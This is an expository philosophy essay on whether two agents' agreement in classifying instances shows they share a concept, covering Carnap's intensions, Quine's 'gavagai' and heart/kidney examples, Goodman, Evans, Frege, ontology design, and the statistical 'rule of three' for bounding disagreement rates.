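# Whether agreement on instances shows that two agents have the same concept

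## What would it mean for two agents to have the same concept?

A concept is what an agent uses to sort things into a kind and to reason about that kind. People have concepts of birds, debts and planets, and a machine that classifies things can have something similar. Two agents can rarely examine each other's concepts directly, but they can judge the same objects and see whether they apply a term to the same ones. Philosophers of language have long asked whether such agreement shows that the agents have the same concept. The question also matters in practice because people, databases and artificial agents often have to translate between vocabularies that developed separately.

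### Two agents in a park

Agent A applies a term to whatever has feathers, and Agent B applies a term to whatever flies. In a city park where the only vertebrates are pigeons, sparrows, dogs and squirrels, they agree on every vertebrate they meet. They would disagree about a bat, which flies but has no feathers, and about a penguin, which has feathers but doesn't fly.

Each animal that both agents have judged is a shared instance. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. In the park, the extension of both terms is the pigeons and the sparrows. Two terms are coextensive over a domain if they have the same extension there, so A's term and B's term are coextensive over the park by day but not over the world's vertebrates. A discriminating instance is one that falls under only one of the two candidate concepts, such as the bat or the penguin.

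The intension of a term is the condition or rule by which an agent decides what the term applies to, including in cases that never occur. Rudolf Carnap's *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) gives the classic behavioural version, in which the intension of a predicate for a speaker is roughly "the general condition which an object must fulfill" before the speaker will apply the predicate to it. A's condition is having feathers and B's is flying.

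A mapping is a claim that one agent's term is equivalent to, narrower than or broader than the other agent's term. "A's term is equivalent to B's term" is a correct mapping for the park by day. For vertebrates in general, none of these mappings is correct, because each term covers something the other leaves out.

An intension in this sense need not be a definition that the agent could recite. *Extensions and Intensions*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, identifies the intension of one's "tiger" concept with the neural pattern that determines whether a visual signal comes from a tiger. Nobody can put such a pattern fully into words. When people do state their criteria, those criteria may not match how they classify examples. The psychologist Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, cites a 2009 survey of scientific societies that study behaviour, whose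 members often gave defining features of "behaviour" that contradicted their own verdicts on examples. Hampton also points out that birds are an unusually clear-cut case. Most everyday categories, such as games, have no set of features shared by all and only their members. The one-line rules for A and B are a simplification to make the example easy to follow.

### Three standards of sameness

The least demanding standard is sample agreement, which requires the two agents to give the same verdicts on the instances they have examined. A and B meet this standard.

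A much stricter standard is agreement in every case, actual or possible. A and B fail it, and would still fail it if every bat, penguin and ostrich died out tomorrow, because B would still reject a penguin if one turned up. Carnap illustrated the general point with two linguists who study the same speaker. They may agree on every object in the world and still ascribe different intensions to the speaker's word, as with the dictionary entries "horse" and "horse or unicorn". Later logicians defined intensions formally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes David Lewis, who credited Carnap with the plan of treating intensions as functions that determine extensions. Such a function takes a possible situation and returns the set of things to which the term applies there. Two terms with the same function apply to the same things in every possible situation,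 whatever goes on inside the agents who use them.

Carnap saw that agents often have no verdict on remote cases. His imaginary German speaker, Karl, has almost no trouble saying which living animals are human, but he has never had a reason to decide about a creature halfway between a man and a dog. Carnap therefore described a vague predicate with two conditions, one for answering yes and one for answering no, with a gap between them. B might have such a gap for a pigeon with a broken wing. Agreement in every case then has to include agreement about where the gaps are.

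The most demanding standard is sameness of rule, meaning how an agent reaches its verdicts, or of role in thought, meaning what it does with them. Counting a figure's sides and counting its angles are different procedures, even though they identify the same figures as triangles in every possible case. Role can differ even when two agents apply a term under the same condition. A third agent might apply a term to exactly the feathered animals, as A does, but only because it stuffs pillows. When an animal falls under the term, A concludes that it hatched from an egg, while the pillow-maker concludes that its feathers can be used as stuffing.

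Probably no one strictly meets this last standard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers long debated whether concepts are prototypes, stored examples or small theories, but came to accept that all three play a part, with different structures at work on different occasions even for the same subject matter. If so, even one person may not always use quite the same rule.

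The standards form a ladder only for agents who have the same information and make no mistakes. An agent's verdict depends on both its rule and its beliefs about the object, so two agents with the same rule can still disagree. David Chalmers points out in *Verbal Disputes* that two people who argue over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can agree on what "murderer" means, even though they disagree about its extension. Their disagreement is about what happened. So a mismatch on an instance, like a match, doesn't settle whether two agents have the same concept.

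### What different tests can reach

Carnap described three ways of investigating an intension, which correspond fairly well to the standards. The investigator can present actual objects or describe possible ones, for instance by pointing at a pigeon and asking B about "a thing like this one, but too heavy to leave the ground". The investigator can also study the agent's internal structure and calculate what it would answer.

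That last method couldn't be applied to human brains in 1955, so Carnap imagined a robot whose blueprint the investigator possesses. The robot has one input for objects, another for descriptions and a third for the predicate in question, and it can affirm, deny or abstain. Carnap judged the blueprint method more powerful than questioning because it can give a general answer about the intension instead of a list of responses. A blueprint would also show the steps that lead to the answer. More recently, Allen's *Carnap's Robot Redux* replaced the robot with a large language model, giving it a definition of a concept and a description of an individual to see whether it would classify the individual as falling under the concept. This tests the model on described cases without examining its internal workings.

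The table shows how much each kind of test can establish. "Doubly labelled" objects are ones that both agents have classified, each in its own vocabulary.

| Kind of test | What it shows directly | What it supports only by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Counting agreements on a sample | Sample agreement | Agreement on the rest of the population behind the sample |
| Matching terms on doubly labelled objects | Which terms coincide or nest on those objects | A mapping over a wider domain |
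| Artificial agents checking terms on shared instances before relying on them | Sample agreement | Agreement on future instances of a similar kind |
| Questions about described or constructed cases | Agreement on those possible cases | Agreement in every possible case |
| Questions about reasons, features or consequences | What the agents report about their rules | Sameness of rule or role |
| A test of understanding designed for people, given to a language model | The model's answers on the test items | Sameness of rule, if the model reaches its answers as people do |
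| Inspection of internal structure | Parts of the process behind the verdicts | Agreement in every case, and sameness of rule, if the inspection is complete enough |

A test that consists only of two agents' verdicts on actual objects can directly establish only that they agree on the sample. Any further conclusion is an inference, and its strength depends on how the sample was drawn as well as on its size.

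### Why sameness matters

Suppose that the two terms in the park are the same word, "bird". At dusk a bat appears. A says that it is not a bird, and B says that it is. They agree that the animal flies and has no feathers, but they seem to contradict each other. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (Miller 2022) describes such a dispute in a Dublin pub. One speaker insisted that Bernie Sanders had won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and another put the figure at 69.8%. Both figures were right, because the first speaker was talking about the Alaskan primary and the second about the Hawaiian one.

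Chalmers proposes banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree. If A and B stop using "bird" and talk about feathers and flight instead, they no longer disagree about the bat.

Chalmers also mentions the reverse case, mere verbal agreement, where two parties assent to the same sentence because they understand it differently. This is more troublesome here than a verbal dispute, because neither party has a reason to ask what the other means. By day, for example, A and B both accept "there are forty birds in the park". If B later relies on A's count of birds to decide how many animals an open-topped enclosure would fail to hold, the answer will be right in the park but badly wrong at the penguin house, because penguins can't fly.

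Philosophers use the term "publicity constraint" for the requirement that different people be able to have the same concept. Hampton attributes a version of it to a 1983 paper by the philosopher Georges Rey. If two people did not have the same concept, they could never settle a factual argument that depended on it, because they would be talking about different things. They can hold conflicting beliefs about birds, but only if they share the concept of a bird.

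In *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, Duhau Girola (2012) rejects the publicity constraint after setting out two motives for it. The first is to explain communication, since people understand each other by attaching the same concepts to the same words. The second is to allow psychological explanations that cover many people. "They went to the sandwich shop because they were hungry and believed it sold sandwiches" applies to a group only if everyone in it has the concepts mentioned. Duhau Girola replies that similar concepts are enough for both purposes, and that often people need only pick out the same things. The difficulty with identity, on this view, is that concepts fine-grained enough to explain how Oedipus could want to marry Jocasta but not his mother, when they were the same woman, are too fine-grained for two people to share. Jerry Fodor had objected that similarity between concepts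 presupposes a notion of identity between them. Duhau Girola grants that this may be true but sees no harm in it, since a theory can say what it would be for two people to have the same concept without claiming that they ever do.

Some evidence suggests that exact sameness is rare, even for ordinary nouns. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people to judge similarity, half of them between animals (such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin) and half between American politicians. When a question was repeated, participants gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the answers were not noise. From the way the answers clustered, the researchers estimated that the population holds at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning. They also found that people overestimated how many others would answer as they did.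 Similarity judgements bear more on a concept's role in thought than on its extension. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale may well agree about which animals are penguins.

### Sharing a topic without sharing a rule

If people's rules differ this much, either they seldom have the same concept or they can have the same concept without having the same rule. Many philosophers accept the second option. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes the view that people share the concept of water because of facts about their surroundings, namely that they interact with the same stuff, H2O, and defer to the same experts.

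Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, develop a position of this kind, starting from what concept identity has to explain. It should explain how people keep to one topic over time and in conversation other than by luck. It should also ground logical relations between thoughts, such as contradiction and entailment, and make sense of joint inquiry into what the topic really is. The park example shows why the logical relations matter. A says, truly in A's sense, that every bird hatched from an egg. B says, truly in B's sense, that bats are birds. Anyone who combines the two statements will conclude that bats hatch from eggs. The argument looks sound, but it is invalid if A and B don't share a concept.

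The Schroeters hold that two concepts are different if they differ in reference, meaning what the thoughts are about. On this view A and B have different concepts, because their terms pick out different animals outside the park. Having the same concept requires the same reference, but the thinker must also find it obvious, without reasoning, that the topic is the same. For example, someone who suspects that a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel grew up to be Emmanuel Macron has two concepts of one man.

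The Schroeters contrast two models of what makes concepts the same. On a matching model, two thoughts involve the same concept if the thinkers' patterns of understanding match, for example in how they apply a term and what they infer from it. The Schroeters reject this as too strict, because a sceptic can deny that Macron is president of France, or even that he is human, and still be talking about Macron. They prefer a relational model, on which having the same concept depends on memory and communication linking the thoughts in a continuous tradition. These links are not sufficient. In an example they take from Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island. The name was in continuous use, but early and late speakers have different concepts because no single reference fits both groups.

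If A and B had built their vocabularies separately, without even indirect communication, they would lack the required link. Oddly, they would then not have the same concept in the Schroeters' strict sense, even if both classified animals by feathers. The Schroeters allow that other ways of individuating concepts may serve other purposes, such as predicting how someone will reason. Predicting what another agent will call the next animal is one such purpose, and whether the agents' rules match matters more for it than their history does.

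### What sameness consists in, and what is evidence of it

Whether being the same concept consists in having the same extension is a separate question from whether having the same extension is evidence of being the same concept. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second, much as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking that the fever is the infection.

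If having the same concept means having the same extension, then sharing a concept is easy, as Duhau Girola notes, because two people share the concept of a cow as long as their concepts refer to the same set of animals. Agreement on instances then leaves open only whether they would also agree about the animals that nobody has checked. If having the same concept means using the same rule, even agreement on every animal would not show that they share the concept, because more than one rule can pick out the same extension.

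Carnap's opponents, led by W. V. Quine, drew a more radical conclusion from that last fact. They held that once the extension is settled, a linguist's choice among the rules that fit it can't be right or wrong. Carnap answered that the choice is an empirical hypothesis like any other in linguistics, since a speaker's replies about possible cases can count for or against it. This seems right in the park example, since B has a definite answer to give about penguins whether or not it ever meets one.

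Verdicts can still be good evidence about a rule, but only against rival rules that would have produced different verdicts. Pointing at one tiger leaves it open whether "tiger" means a dangerous animal, a male tiger or a yellow thing, and pointing at more animals removes some of these readings. The agreement between A and B likewise rules out B's term meaning "has four legs", because B rejected the dogs. It does not show whether B's rule is about feathers or flight, since both rules predict every verdict that B gave and would predict the same verdicts for more pigeons.

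## Can two concepts cover exactly the same things and still differ?

In the park, the animals with feathers are the same ones that fly, but this isn't true everywhere, because bats fly without feathers. Philosophers have looked for pairs of concepts that apply to exactly the same animals everywhere. The best-known pair comes from *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951). "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same animals, yet they differ in meaning.

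Quine's "perhaps" is needed, because insects have a tube-shaped heart but no kidneys, and a patient who has lost both kidneys and lives on dialysis still has a heart. Among healthy vertebrates, though, the two terms apply to the same animals. If one agent sorts vertebrates by whether they have a heart and another by whether they have a kidney, the two will agree about every healthy one they examine. But they are checking for different things, since the heart pumps blood and the kidney filters it. Their agreement depends on how vertebrates happen to have evolved.

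"Triangular" and "trilateral" are a harder pair. A polygon is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Every side has two ends and every corner joins two ends, so any polygon has as many corners as sides. Even a change in the laws of nature could not produce a polygon that was triangular without being trilateral. If an intension is a function from possible situations to extensions, the two terms have the same intension. Yet someone can see that a figure has three sides and still need a moment to realise it must have three angles.

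The difference can matter when the agents' rules are slightly incomplete. Suppose one machine identifies triangles by counting straight strokes and another by counting corners. A zigzag of three strokes has only two corners, so the machines will disagree about it unless both first check that the figure is closed. If they do check, they will agree on every figure, and only their internal workings will show that they use different rules.

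Quine used the example of hearts and kidneys in asking whether anyone could explain sameness of meaning without assuming it. He considered a test that goes back to Leibniz, in which two terms are synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. In a language that only describes how things are, terms with the same extension always pass, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would count as synonyms. Adding the adverb "necessarily" to the language makes the test stricter. It is necessarily true that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has a kidney. Quine objected that nobody can understand "necessarily" in this strict sense without already knowing which sentences are true by virtue of meaning alone, which sameness of meaning was supposed to help explain.

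Quine accepted that agreement in extension falls far short of synonymy, but he doubted that anyone had a clear account of what was missing. He thought agreement in extension was as close to synonymy as anyone needs for most purposes. According to the philosopher Sofia Stein, he held that a purely extensional language is enough for speakers and scientists to agree on which objects they mean.

### The case for going by extension

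Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, seems at first to take the extensionalist side. As *Some Fregean Considerations on Predicates and Their Reference* explains, he held that only objects can be identical and that concepts are not objects, but that a relation "corresponding to identity" holds between two concepts whenever their extensions coincide. He modelled concepts on mathematical functions. The expressions x² − 1 and (x + 1)(x − 1) require different calculations but give the same value for every number. For Frege, a concept is a function whose value is true or false, so two concepts that have the same value for every object are as close to identical as concepts can be.

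This helps the extensionalist less than it appears to, because Frege used "concept" for what a word stands for and "sense" for a thinker's way of picking it out. In the notes translated as *Passages from "Comments on 'Über Sinn und Bedeutung'"*, he extended the distinction between sense and reference from names to concept words. "Triangular" and "trilateral" can then have different senses even though the concepts they stand for coincide. When people ask whether two agents have the same concept, they are often asking about something closer to Frege's senses.

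Nelson Goodman distrusted meanings even more than Quine did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) quotes a 1947 letter in which Goodman told Quine and Morton White that he could not even say which sentences were analytic, or true by meaning alone. He had no definition of a good inductive prediction either, but he could at least recognise examples. His 1949 paper *On Likeness of Meaning* tries to explain meaning using only extensions, the things terms apply to. In his view, the great advantage of extensions is that people can find out about them, and can decide by induction that two terms have the same extension "without knowing exactly all the things they apply to".

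"Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so they have the same extension, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman explained the difference by looking at compound terms such as "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture", which apply to different pictures. He called the extension of a term by itself its primary extension, and the extensions of its compounds its secondary extensions. On his account, two terms have the same meaning if and only if they match in both. This helps in comparing two agents because pictures are actual objects. Agents who will never meet a unicorn can still sort the same drawings, so the drawings provide extra shared instances without any need to ask about imaginary animals.

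But the method distinguishes too many terms. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a description of a bachelor, though a contradictory one, and not a description of an unmarried man. Goodman counted "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" as compounds like any others, so the two terms differ in secondary extension. The same construction works for any two words, including "triangular" and "trilateral", and Goodman accepted that no two different expressions are exactly synonymous. Terms can still be more or less alike in meaning. They are more alike if only contrived compounds separate them, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried man", and less alike if interesting ones do, as with "unicorn" and "centaur".

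One may also doubt that compounds avoid intensions. A child can't learn what a unicorn-picture is by comparing it with a unicorn, so sorting the pictures seems to require some idea of what a unicorn would look like. And if the terms belong to different languages, it isn't obvious which compounds to compare. *A reconception of meaning* keeps Goodman's idea that synonymy is a matter of degree but measures it by how far one expression can replace another in the relevant contexts, including quotations. It rejects Goodman's proof that no two expressions are exactly alike in meaning, and claims that its account, unlike the usual version of Goodman's, can compare meanings across languages.

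### Asking about cases that never occur

Rudolf Carnap preferred to widen the range of cases to include possible situations. In his 1947 book *Meaning and Necessity*, he proposed that terms are interchangeable in a sentence governed by a word such as "necessarily" only if they have the same intension. He represented each possible situation by a state-description, which settles whether each basic sentence in a language is true or false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a sentence is necessary in this system if it is true in every state-description.

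Carnap's test with described cases applies the same idea to a living speaker. For hearts and kidneys, the linguist would describe an animal that has a heart but cleans its blood with some organ other than kidneys, and ask whether the speaker's word applied to it. Carnap thought the described cases could break the laws of nature, so the linguist should get the speaker to consider such an animal even if the speaker is convinced that a law makes it impossible. He also imagined a dictionary that translated the German *Einhorn* as "goblin" and *Kobold* as "unicorn". Since neither creature exists, no judgment about an actual thing would count against the dictionary. Carnap doubted that any linguist, or anyone who had picked up both languages in daily life, would accept it.

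The test works only if the speaker has an answer. Carnap noted that the oldest chemistry books listed many properties of water or sulphuric acid without indicating which ones made a substance water or sulphuric acid. The chemists who wrote them may not have decided. Chemists later chose the molecular formula, and then the structure diagram. Two early chemists could have agreed about every sample in the laboratory, and there might have been no fact about whether they would have agreed about a liquid that behaved like water but had a different composition.

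The test fails on triangles for a different reason. Carnap admitted only cases that the linguist can describe without contradiction, and a polygon with three sides and four angles can't be described that way. His 1947 formal system also has trouble with triangles, which follows from an objection in Quine's 1951 paper. State-descriptions combine basic sentences freely. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are both basic, some state-description makes both true, so the system doesn't count "no bachelor is married" as necessary. Likewise, if "triangular" and "trilateral" are both basic terms, some state-description makes a figure triangular but not trilateral, which is impossible. An added rule can exclude such combinations, but then the two terms match in every remaining case and the system can't distinguish them.

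Carnap defined a finer relation, intensional isomorphism, which holds between two expressions if they have the same structure and their corresponding parts have the same intensions. "Having three angles" and "having three sides" have the same structure, but "angle" and "side" have different intensions, so the phrases differ even though they are true of the same figures in every possible case. This seems right, but the relation can only distinguish them because they have parts. If one agent has a single unstructured word for triangular figures and the other has one for trilateral figures, there are no parts to compare, and the words count as isomorphic.

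### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Carnap's linguist can describe an imaginary animal only after learning a good deal of the speaker's language. In the chapter *Translation and Meaning* of *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked what a linguist could find out before that. He imagined someone trying to learn a language with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

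To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Listening isn't enough, because a speaker who sees a rabbit may say the word for "rabbit", "white" or "animal", but will usually say only one at a time, so the linguist won't learn that the speaker would have accepted the others too. The linguist must also work out which replies mean yes and no, for example by repeating the speaker's remarks back and seeing which reply this usually gets.

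Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence as the class of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of input to the senses over a short fixed period, such as the light that reaches the eyes between the removal of one blindfold and the fitting of the next. A stimulation σ prompts assent if there is some stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent if asked after σ′, and would then assent if asked again after σ. This condition excludes a sentence such as "someone is away tracking a giraffe", which a speaker might accept all day whatever was in view. Quine spoke of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit prompts assent just as a real one does.

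Stimulus meaning, on which computer scientists have since based a protocol for artificial agents, is in one way finer than extension. Like Carnap's test, it separates "unicorn" from "goblin", because some stimulations would prompt assent to one and not the other. It can also separate terms that are true of the same actual things. American five-cent coins once had an Indian's head on the front and a buffalo on the back, so people called them both "Indian nickels" and "buffalo nickels". A novice who sees a coin with the Indian's head but a different back may well conclude that not all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels. An expert would conclude that the coin was a fake and withhold both names. The terms therefore differ in stimulus meaning for the novice but not for the expert, even though both people started out believing that the terms applied to the same coins.

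Suppose exactly the same stimulations prompt assent to "Gavagai" and to "Rabbit". Quine pointed out that the word "gavagai" might still be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, rather than of rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of one, and vice versa. The word might also apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or name the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Assent and dissent to "Gavagai?" would be the same in each case.

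Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part of it and at a stage of its life. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" Since an ear and a foot are different parts, a yes would rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning, but only if the linguist has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". If those words mean "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker could say yes even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". Quine claimed that a translator can always protect an unusual translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of other expressions in this way.

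"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. "Rabbit" and "rabbit part" differ even in extension, since an ear is a rabbit part and not a rabbit, yet every verdict on them matches. Terms can therefore have the same stimulus meaning without having the same extension, and the nickels example shows that the reverse is also possible.

Saying that two agents have judged the same instances also assumes that they divide the world into the same instances. Suppose that B's term in the park applies to undetached parts of flying animals. When a pigeon lands, A and B both say yes. They will go on agreeing until someone asks how many there are, and then B's answer will be far higher. A researcher who gives both agents a numbered set of photographs, each with one animal outlined, has already divided up the scene for them. If they agree on every photograph,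 that is evidence about how they classify outlined animals, but not about whether they would have drawn the same outlines.

Quine thought the problem was manageable within a single language. An English speaker will reject "all rabbits are undetached rabbit parts and vice versa", which is enough to distinguish the two terms in English. Agents who already share words for "all", "are" and "the same" can ask each other such questions directly. The linguist can't, because he has to translate those words too.

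### A reply to Quine

Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), gave a reply that depends on how words combine. A linguist who has translated one of the speaker's words as "white" can show the speaker a brown rabbit with one white foot and ask, "White gavagai?" The speaker should assent if "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, since the foot is a white one, but dissent if it applies to whole rabbits. Dissent would therefore be evidence that "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits, and the linguist can get it without first translating "the same".

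Someone who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can answer that the speaker's word for "white" means "part of a white animal" when it occurs next to "gavagai". But the speaker also uses that word for snow and milk, so it would need a different meaning there. This translation needs another adjustment for each new adjective, while translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" needs none. Evans held that a theory of a language should explain how its speakers understand combinations of words they have never heard before, and a theory with a special clause for each combination doesn't explain this well.

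Quine could accept all this and say that the simpler translation is merely more convenient. The two sides really differ over whether its simplicity is also evidence that it is correct. In most sciences, when one hypothesis explains the observations simply and its rival needs constant repair, that counts as evidence that the first is true. It is hard to see why the study of language should be an exception. Still, "white gavagai" won't distinguish rabbits from their momentary stages, because a stage is white exactly when the rabbit is white at that moment. For that, the linguist needs sentences about the past, such as "this gavagai was brown last summer."

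Another reply is that rabbits are more natural units than scattered rabbits or momentary stages, so perhaps a word refers to them by default. Valente's 2019 paper on communication raises an objection to a related proposal that also applies here. If our concepts always picked out the most natural candidate, nobody could deliberately think about unnatural ones, such as Goodman's "grue", an artificial mixture of green and blue. The most natural candidate may still be a reasonable first guess about what another agent means, provided that the agent's other verdicts can overturn it.

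Evidence can also come from inside the speaker, as Carnap suggested with his robot. Quine declined to look there because he was interested in usage that other people can observe and correct. That restriction seems unnecessary for anyone who wants to know how an agent divides up a scene. A device that keeps track of one rabbit as it disappears behind a bush and comes out again is treating the rabbit as a single lasting thing, even if it would give the same answers to "Gavagai?" without doing so.

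### Blocks on a table

Computer scientists met a version of the same problem when they began to write ontologies, the systems of classes and relations through which databases exchange information. A standard definition of an ontology is a specification of a shared conceptualisation. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, trace the term "conceptualisation" to Genesereth and Nilsson, who defined it in 1987 as a set of objects together with a set of relations between them, where each relation is just a list of the objects that stand in it. This definition takes the division into objects as given, so Quine's question doesn't arise. But it counts two relations with the same list as one relation, even if they differ in meaning.

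Nicola Guarino objected that such a list describes only one state of the world, and he illustrated this with blocks on a table. Suppose that block *a* is on block *b*, and block *c* is on block *d*. The relation "on" is then the list (*a*, *b*), (*c*, *d*). If someone moves *a* on to *c*, the list becomes (*a*, *c*), (*c*, *d*). By the 1987 definition, the conceptualisation has changed, even though nobody has changed their mind about what "on" means.

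The blocks also show the opposite fault. In the first arrangement, *a* is above *b* and *c* is above *d*, so "above" has the same list as "on". An agent who recorded which blocks were on others and one who recorded which were above others would agree about every pair. Moving *a* onto *c* separates the two relations without adding a block, because *a* is now above *d* but not on it.

Guarino and colleagues replaced the lists with functions of the kind Lewis described. Their 2009 version defines a conceptualisation as a set of objects, a set of possible worlds and a set of intensional relations, each of which gives a list for every world. "On" and "above" are then different functions, even in a room where nobody ever builds a stack of three. "Triangular" and "trilateral" are still the same function, because they apply to the same figures in every possible world.

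It is also a doubtful account of what people have in their heads. As Fabry and colleagues report, Fabian Neuhaus objected in 2017 that nobody's brain contains information about every possible situation, and that people can know birches and aspens are different kinds of tree without being able to tell them apart. Such a person has concepts of both but can't work out the extension of either. If they later learn to distinguish the trees, their conception of them changes while the extensions stay the same. Neuhaus still considered the functions useful for modelling how people classify things, as long as nobody mistakes them for the conceptions themselves.

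### What communication requires

Duhau Girola thought that picking out the same things is often enough for two agents to communicate, but sometimes it isn't. Valente, in *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, takes an example from Brian Loar. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Neither realises that he is also the man being interviewed on the television in front of them. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television, and Jones takes Smith to mean the man on the train. Jones has misunderstood the remark, because Jones is thinking of the right man only by luck.

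Valente's remedy is to exclude concepts that apply to the same things only by luck. Two concepts have *conceptually guaranteed sameness of extension* if thinkers can know that the concepts apply to the same things just by understanding the rules for using them. Suppose one rule picks out the one and only F, and another picks out the one and only thing that is both F and G. Anyone who understands both rules can see that they can't pick out different things. The second rule might pick out nothing, if the only F isn't G, so the guarantee is only that the two coincide if both pick something out.

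This condition separates the two pairs at the start of the section. Anyone who understands "triangular" and "trilateral" can work out from the words alone that they apply to the same polygons, by counting corners and the ends of sides. Working out that creatures with hearts have kidneys also takes knowledge of anatomy. On Valente's view, an agent who sorts polygons by sides and another who sorts them by angles can communicate about them properly even though their concepts differ. If one agent sorts vertebrates by hearts and another by kidneys, they are relying on a fact about animals that they may not know.

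The guarantee can also come from deference, where one person means by a word whatever another person means by it. In 1846 the astronomer Le Verrier used "Neptune" for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Valente imagines a brother of Le Verrier's, Baptiste, who knows only that Neptune is some astronomical body Le Verrier keeps talking about. Baptiste uses the name for whatever Le Verrier uses it for. Their rules have little in common, but Baptiste can be sure they are talking about the same thing. Someone who can't tell birches from aspens may be in the same position if they use the words for whatever foresters use them for.

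Two agents can agree too easily if one defers to the other. A traveller called Dolores hears a stranger make a sound and forms a concept of whatever that sound refers to. If the sound happens to be a word, her concept is certain to have the right extension, although she has understood nothing. Valente replies that Baptiste, unlike Dolores, knows something about the speaker's intentions, but leaves open how much a person needs to know. The same worry applies to any agent that adopts another's label by definition, because it gets a perfect match without being able to sort new objects by itself.

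The condition may also be too strict for ordinary words. In an experiment that Valente cites, researchers asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body. Half stopped at the wrist and half carried on to the fingertips. It would be extreme to say that these two groups can't really disagree about anything to do with arms. Valente suggests requiring a guarantee only for the possibilities that matter in the conversation. Two Dutch doctors discussing a broken elbow would then be talking about the same thing, but they might not be if the patient had a broken finger.

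Another way to allow for partial mismatch is to measure how similar two concepts are. Besides the objection that similarity presupposes identity, Fodor had a more practical one. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), he and Ernie Lepore argued that nobody knows how to construct the notion of similarity that such a measure would need. A measure called Proportion is meant to supply one. It scores pairs of concepts with different contents, and the claim is that people whose concepts score highly enough can still understand each other, agree and disagree.

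Such a measure can't rely only on the share of actual cases in which two concepts both apply or both fail to apply. On that measure, the two Dutch uses of "arm" would score lower because they differ on every hand. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would get a perfect score on any sample of healthy vertebrates, even though they differ on the dialysis patient who has a heart but no kidneys.

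## How much does agreement on a sample of instances show?

If two agents agree about a few hundred animals, their terms may have the same extension or may differ only on rare animals. An observer can't tell which from the sample, but can work out how often the agents could differ without the sample being likely to reveal it.

### Three hundred agreements in a row

Let *p* be the disagreement rate, the probability that the two agents judge a randomly drawn instance differently. The probability that they agree on all of *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is at least 1%, the chance of 300 agreements in a row is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Such a run would therefore be surprising unless *p* was below about 1%, and statisticians say that it puts *p* below 1% at 95% confidence.

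For other sample sizes, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication in their own patients. It examined published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

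The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, a sample has at most a 5% chance of producing a limit below it. It does not mean that *p* has a 95% probability of being below 1%, which would depend on how plausible the various values of *p* were beforehand. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 agreements, and no finite number lowers it to zero. If the agents sometimes disagree, calculating the limit requires a different formula, such as the Wilson bound.

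The calculation assumes independent draws from the same source that the conclusion is about. Suppose A, who judges by feathers, and B, who judges by flight, agree about 300 vertebrates in the park by day. This supports the conclusion that they disagree about fewer than 1% of the vertebrates one meets there by day, and in fact they disagree about none. But suppose bats, about which they would disagree, make up one in twenty of the vertebrates one would meet over a full day and night. Sixty draws spread around the clock would have about a 95% chance of including a bat, while 3,000 draws by day would have no chance, even though agreement on all of them would lower the limit to 0.1%.

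Repeated sightings cause a similar problem. If the 300 sightings are all of the same few tame pigeons, the agents have judged only a few animals. A limit for the whole sample may also be too low for part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule of three separately to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. Similarly, if only 30 of the 300 vertebrates are sparrows, the limit on disagreement about sparrows is about 10%.

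Finding no disagreement also shows little if nobody would have noticed one. For drug trials that report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. An observer who writes down only the animals that both agents pick out will never record a disagreement. An observer who lets B hear A's verdict first is also likely to miss disagreements if B tends to copy A.

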